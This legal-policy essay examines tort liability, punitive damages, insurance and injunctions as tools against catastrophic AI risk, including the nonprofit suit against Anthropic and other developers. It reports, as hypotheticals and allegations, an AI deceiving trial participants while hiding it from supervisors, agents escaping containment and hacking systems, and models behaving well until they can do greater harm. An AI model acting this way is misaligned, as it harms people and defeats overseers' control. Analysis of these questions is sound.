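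- For society, 0.5 percent of $100 trillion is $500 billion.
- For a developer worth $1.75 trillion, which can lose no more than that, 0.5 percent is $8.75 billion.

The precaution would benefit society by 25 times its cost, but a developer that cares only about money will not buy it. Liability would still lead the developer to pay for any equally effective precaution that cost less than $8.75 billion. If the catastrophe were human extinction, damages would give the developer no reason to spend anything, because nobody would be left to sue. Weil adds that a lesser disaster could stop the courts from functioning.

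The example assumes strict liability. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better, because a company that takes enough care may owe nothing even if the catastrophe happens. In the example, a developer that could count on this would save 1 percent of $1.75 trillion, or $17.5 billion. That would justify a $15 billion precaution, but not the $20 billion one. In practice the saving would be smaller, because trials are expensive and a jury might wrongly find the company careless. Ramakrishnan considers the problem severe under either rule.

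He also thinks the threat of bankruptcy could make a company more dangerous. A developer that has already caused a disaster may have years before a court makes it pay. It might use that time to race to build a more powerful and profitable system, since it would have little left to lose.

Insurance could give victims more to collect, but coverage is small compared with the possible losses. In October 2025, Semafor described a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, though the figure was disputed. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Econofact explains that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents to predict large losses.

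Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its share-offering documents. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs, the November 10, 2026 version warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) describes a narrower warning, that no single insurer may have the capacity. The difference matters because insurers can share a risk that is too big for one of them. But they would need to pool an enormous amount of money to cover even a $1 trillion loss, let alone the $100 trillion in the example.

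### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

In May 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues concluded that tort law could fill gaps until Congress or the states regulated frontier AI, but could not make a company take enough care against harms larger than its own value. Weil agreed that August that existing law fails in this way, but argued that courts or legislatures could fix it. He had already proposed a way to do so in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the risk of the catastrophe.

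His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each. The company can pay such a sum, and its competitors would have a reason to avoid similar risks.

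This calculation holds only if a risky deployment is almost certain to lead to a lawsuit. If only one in ten risky deployments did, the award would have to be $20 billion to deter as strongly. As the chance of a lawsuit falls, the necessary award grows, until the company again can't pay it.

The jury would also need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil admits that this is a formidable problem, but says that regulators face it too, and before any failure has shown them how the system behaves. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks regulation avoids estimating risk, but regulators can often manage with a rougher estimate. If the jury put the risk at 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the punitive award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, while a rule requiring outside safety tests might make sense at either figure.

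Weil and the other three also disagree about innovation. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could discourage useful AI, because developers would pay for all the harm their systems do but collect only part of the benefit. Weil would address this by subsidizing useful work. Ramakrishnan has since replied that a general subsidy would not stop a company from disabling a useful feature that exposed it to lawsuits.

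### What would have to change

Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove against an AI developer. He wants courts to award them for ordinary negligence or under strict liability, and says state courts have the power to make this change. The change may not always be necessary. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would risk punitive damages under existing law if it released a dangerous model and then argued that it had no way to reduce the risk.

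The size of the awards is a harder problem. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said punitive awards much more than nine times the compensation would rarely satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Weil says some precedents support high multiples, but a state court or legislature cannot override a constitutional limit.

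Compulsory insurance would avoid that limit, though only a legislature could impose it. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not find an insurer, or investors to put up the money instead, could not deploy its model. If Anthropic is right about the insurers, such a law could effectively ban the riskiest models. But a legislature might avoid that result by requiring only as much coverage as insurers would sell. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually insist on a cap, which would leave the largest harms uncovered.

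Judges can make new law only when someone brings them a dispute, so if the change comes from them, a warning case has to come first. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a tort case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle, as Garcia did. A statute could change developers' behavior before the first accident, because companies respond to the expectation of having to pay. For that reason, Weil favors early legislation and says he is not arguing for judge-made law.

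Even with a statute, damages would deter developers only if they expected smaller accidents to lead to lawsuits. Weil concedes that his plan works badly if such accidents are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent them do little to prevent a catastrophe. The Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face are evidence that smaller accidents happen. The second possibility is more worrying, because a developer could respond to those incidents by building stronger test environments, which might prevent another escape of the same kind but would do little to stop a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do much greater harm.

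## Whether a judge would order a halt before harm occurs

Unlike damages, an injunction can stop a training run directly, but a plaintiff has to win the case to get a permanent one. A plaintiff who thinks the catastrophe could come before then has to ask for a preliminary injunction, which the judge must rule on while still unsure who is right.

### How likely the harm must be

The federal test comes from Winter v. NRDC (2008), in which environmental groups sought limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it can injure whales and dolphins. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. The appeals court had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which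 the Supreme Court called too lenient.

Harm is irreparable if money cannot make up for it later, so an AI catastrophe would qualify. Plaintiffs would find it much harder to show that a catastrophe is likely. Even Dario Amodei's 25 percent estimate would not make one more likely than not. A preliminary injunction is also meant to prevent harm that would occur before the court decides the case. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that courts had sometimes accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff was very likely to win. That would help these plaintiffs little, because their legal claims are uncertain too.

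The majority in Winter added that even if the sonar would injure the animals, the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed that harm. AI developers could make a similar argument about competition with China. The Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale AI regulation partly because of that competition, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Judges defer more to military officers than to software companies, but the government could file a brief supporting the companies.

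Winter does not bind state courts. California judges consider both the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer while the case is pending, and a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. This helps a plaintiff who fears an enormous harm, but a plaintiff with no chance of winning cannot get an injunction, however great the harm. California also requires most private plaintiffs to post security to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. A nonprofit could not post security for even a small part of what a halt would cost an AI developer. Public officials are exempt.

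### Stopping a nuisance in advance

Courts can stop a public nuisance before it hurts anyone, but they traditionally do so only if the harm is highly probable. In Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court found that a hazardous-waste dump met this standard and upheld a trial judge's order to close it and remove the waste. The company had permits from the state's environmental agency. But part of the site lay above an abandoned coal mine, and the village's experts testified that the ground would sink and crack the trenches, letting toxic liquid seep out, and that some of the chemicals could react and explode. The company's experts disagreed, and the trial lasted 104 days.

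The village could point to a particular site, a list of its chemicals and a physical explanation of how they would escape. AI plaintiffs can now describe how agents get out of a test environment, but nobody can trace the path from there to mass death in the same detail. The Illinois judge also did not have to predict what an unbuilt model could do.

Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the standard was too strict. In his view, a court should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. His approach would suit plaintiffs in AI cases much better than the majority's, but a concurring opinion is not binding even in Illinois.

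When Tamlyn Hunt brought a nuisance claim in Hawaii, OpenAI argued that nuisance law doesn't cover "potential and abstract harm that may result from the use of a lawful product," according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). The judge found that Hunt lacked standing and did not decide the point. Wilsonville is a good answer to the objection that the harm is only potential, and the court in that case ruled against the dump despite its permits. The objection that the harm is abstract is harder for plaintiffs to answer, because the Illinois court relied on a very concrete account of the danger.

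State courts disagree about whether public nuisance law covers the marketing of lawful products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a drug company's marketing of opioids, but a California appeals court held in People v. ConAgra (2017) that paint companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous. California is therefore a better place to bring a nuisance claim over a lawful product, although the hazard in ConAgra already existed because the paint was on people's walls.

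### Multiplying the odds by the stakes

Ryan's idea resembles a formula that Judge Richard Posner set out in American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products (1986), a dispute between a manufacturer of surgical staplers and its distributor. Posner wrote that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

Here P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it.

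Suppose that a plaintiff has a 5 percent chance of winning and that a halt would cost the developers $100 billion. There is also a 0.1 percent chance that, before trial, a new model will cause a catastrophe that the halt would have prevented. The result depends on how the judge values the catastrophe:

- **At $10 trillion**, Hp is 0.1 percent of that, or $10 billion. The plaintiff's side of the formula is 5 percent of $10 billion, or $0.5 billion. The developers' side is 95 percent of $100 billion, or $95 billion, so the judge should deny the injunction.
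- **At 8 billion lives worth $10 million each**, the loss is $80,000 trillion and Hp is $80 trillion. The plaintiff's side is now $4 trillion, while the developers' side is still $95 billion, so the judge should grant it.

With the second valuation, the strength of the plaintiff's legal case hardly matters, because the judge should grant the injunction even if the plaintiff had only a 1 in 800 chance of winning at trial. If the chance of winning stayed at 5 percent, a 1 in 42,000 chance of extinction would justify the injunction. Almost anyone could then stop almost any activity by describing how it might end the world, unless the judge was willing to call the probability zero.

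The developers could use the same method. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose a halt would delay medical advances that could have saved 1 percent of them, or 600,000 people. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $6 trillion. If the judge counts those deaths as a harm of a wrongly granted injunction, the figure on the developers' side rises to about $5.8 trillion, and the judge should deny the injunction after all. Neither side could support its figure with reliable evidence.

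Judge Luther Swygert, who dissented in American Hospital Supply, worried that lawyers would use numbers to make their arguments look more precise than they were. That worry is much stronger in a lawsuit to prevent AI catastrophe than in a dispute over staplers, where a distributor's accounts show roughly what it could lose.

The law professor Eric Johnson addresses the same problem in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), about attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. In Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy, federal courts dismissed a suit against the project without deciding whether the fear was justified. Johnson recognizes that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works badly when the possible loss is total, but he doesn't think judges should simply defer to the physicists.

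He proposes that a judge who cannot follow the science should examine how far to trust the people who say the project is safe. The theory behind their assurances might be wrong, or their calculations might contain mistakes. Their organization might discourage doubts, and their careers might depend on going ahead. Judges often assess the reliability of experts and institutions, and can do so without learning particle physics.

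Johnson's method works better for AI than for the collider. The physicists agreed that their machine was safe, while leaders of AI companies have said that their technology could destroy civilization. OpenAI was also slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face, which gives a judge good reason to doubt assurances about containment. But to order a halt, a federal judge would need to find both a likely catastrophe and a probable violation of the law, and doubts about a company's assurances don't establish that a catastrophe is likely.

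### A halt until someone studies the danger

In Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler (1985), a court stopped an experiment without finding that it was dangerous. Scientists at the University of California wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria genetically altered to reduce frost damage. The National Institutes of Health had approved the test, which would have been among the first deliberate releases of a genetically engineered organism. Opponents feared the bacteria would spread.

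A federal appeals court upheld an injunction against the experiment because the agency had not adequately assessed its environmental effects, as the National Environmental Policy Act requires. But the court refused to block the agency from approving other experiments of this kind. The lawsuit delayed the experiment until 1987, when researchers sprayed the bacteria.

The plaintiffs in Heckler could rely on a statute that required a federal agency to study the risk first. A private AI developer doesn't need federal approval to train a model, so plaintiffs usually have no agency decision to challenge. If a legislature required a safety assessment before training, a judge wouldn't have to estimate the chance of extinction to stop a company that had skipped it. New York's disclosure requirement comes closest to such a law, but only the state's Attorney General can enforce it.

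### Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic

Four nonprofits made the broadest request for a halt so far when they sued Anthropic and four other developers under the UCL, California's unfair competition statute. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the suit in San Francisco on November 12, 2026.

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want a court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had when the nonprofits sued. They also want the companies barred from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones on their own.

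The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, according to the blog Bot Mutiny in *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- having AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would surpass them
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
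- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The UCL lets a plaintiff sue over a business practice that breaks another law. Hacking fits this rule most easily of the five because breaking into a computer is already a crime, although the plaintiffs would still have to prove that the company is legally responsible for what its agents did. No statute forbids building a superintelligence, so the nonprofits need to show that the work is a public nuisance or that it is "unfair," a much vaguer term in the UCL. Swenson reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems, which are the usual elements of a nuisance claim.

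Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs allege that AI agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. They also cite reports that the companies were investigating thousands of incidents in which models acted without human intervention. If they prove these allegations, a judge could order better containment or stop the companies from running agents with internet access. But judges generally fit an injunction to the violation, and a ban on all more capable models would go far beyond preventing break-ins.

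The nonprofits rely heavily on statements by the companies' leaders to justify the wider order. They quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world," Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon," and a Google DeepMind paper that raised the possibility of harms that "permanently destroy humanity." A company's own statements are usually admissible against it. But Altman's remark is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it looks, because he made it before he ran the company, and Musk's warnings do not prove what Google or Meta believes.

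The commentator Pascal Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but the case for this injunction much harder to make. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), he objects that the nonprofits tend to equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. People use aircraft and medicines that nobody can predict perfectly, because they can test and monitor them. The nonprofits can answer that the agents escaped despite the companies' tests and monitoring. But that is evidence of poor safeguards, which a company could promise to improve.

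Claims Journal reported that Meta declined to comment on the suit and that the other companies did not immediately respond. No defendant had filed a response by November 13, and Bot Mutiny found no ruling.

### Narrower requests from the states

Florida has asked for a less drastic order. Its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, and a federal judge later sent the case back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state judge for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November.

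A company can comply with such an order and keep working, so a mistaken injunction would do less harm. Uthmeier also argues that OpenAI has little basis to object, since its leaders have publicly supported slowing down. In his motion, he says they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But a company may want rules that bind everyone and still object to an order that binds only itself. OpenAI responded to Florida by calling for industry-wide policies, according to Claims Journal.

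OpenAI also said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause suggests that a temporary halt would harm OpenAI less than it might otherwise claim, but it also lets the company argue that there is nothing for a judge to prevent before trial. Florida could reply that OpenAI can end the pause whenever it likes.

Eight other states sued OpenAI in October to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. This condition might amount to a complete halt on this kind of research, because there is no accepted way to prove that a model is aligned.

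### Leaving economic policy to others

California judges can refuse an injunction under the UCL even when a plaintiff has a plausible claim. They do so most often when the case would require them to set complex economic policy or do the work of a regulatory agency. In Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare (2001), a hospital's owner sued a health insurer after a company the insurer had paid to manage patients' care went bankrupt. The appeals court declined to intervene because a remedy would have required judges to decide how the health insurance industry should divide its financial risks.

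AI companies could object that a judge deciding whether to order a halt would have to weigh catastrophic risk against medical progress, jobs, investment and competition with China. OpenAI made a similar argument in Hawaii, where it said that Hunt's complaints would require the court to balance "competing society-wide policy interests," according to MLex. The companies could also say that elected officials are dealing with the problem. California's legislature chose disclosure over a ban when it passed SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September 2026 that asks companies to commission outside safety checks.

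The nonprofits' best answer is that there is no licensing agency to defer to and that the White House accord, according to EconoTimes, has no mandatory timeline or penalties. SB 53 also preserves other legal remedies. California's Supreme Court held in Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular (1999) that the UCL cannot be used against conduct the legislature has permitted, but that a practice is not permitted merely because no statute forbids it.

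California courts have also agreed to hear cases that depended on ordinary legal questions. In Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan (2010), an appeals court allowed a UCL suit over a health plan's refusal to cover certain autism therapies, because the judge would mainly have to interpret a contract and a statute. A claim that a company's agents broke into computers resembles Arce, while a claim that nobody should build superintelligence looks more like Desert Healthcare.

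### Writing and supervising the order

An injunction has to be clear enough for a company to know what would violate it, because a judge can punish disobedience as contempt. The nonprofits' central term, "more capable," is hard to define. A new model might be better at mathematics but worse at writing, or it might perform no better but be much cheaper to run. A company might also give an existing model better tools, or train it to follow safety instructions more reliably, which is a kind of capability too.

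The judge could instead limit the computing power that a company uses for training. SB 53 uses a similar measure to decide which models it covers. Computing power would be easier to measure, but a company could still build stronger models with more efficient methods. Under the ban on autonomous AI research, if a person approves a plan that an AI system wrote and the system then runs a thousand experiments, the judge would have to decide whether the person or the system was directing the research.

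Someone would also have to check compliance. Training takes place inside private data centers, and outsiders may not learn about a new model until its developer announces it. California judges may refuse a UCL injunction that would be too burdensome to monitor when a better remedy is available. They could appoint outside experts to help. In the federal government's antitrust case against Microsoft, a 2002 court order set up a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code, and the court's supervision lasted until 2011. But Microsoft had agreed to most of those terms in a settlement, and the experts checked how it treated competitors. Experts supervising an AI halt would have to judge whether each new system was more capable than the last, probably while the company disputed their tests.
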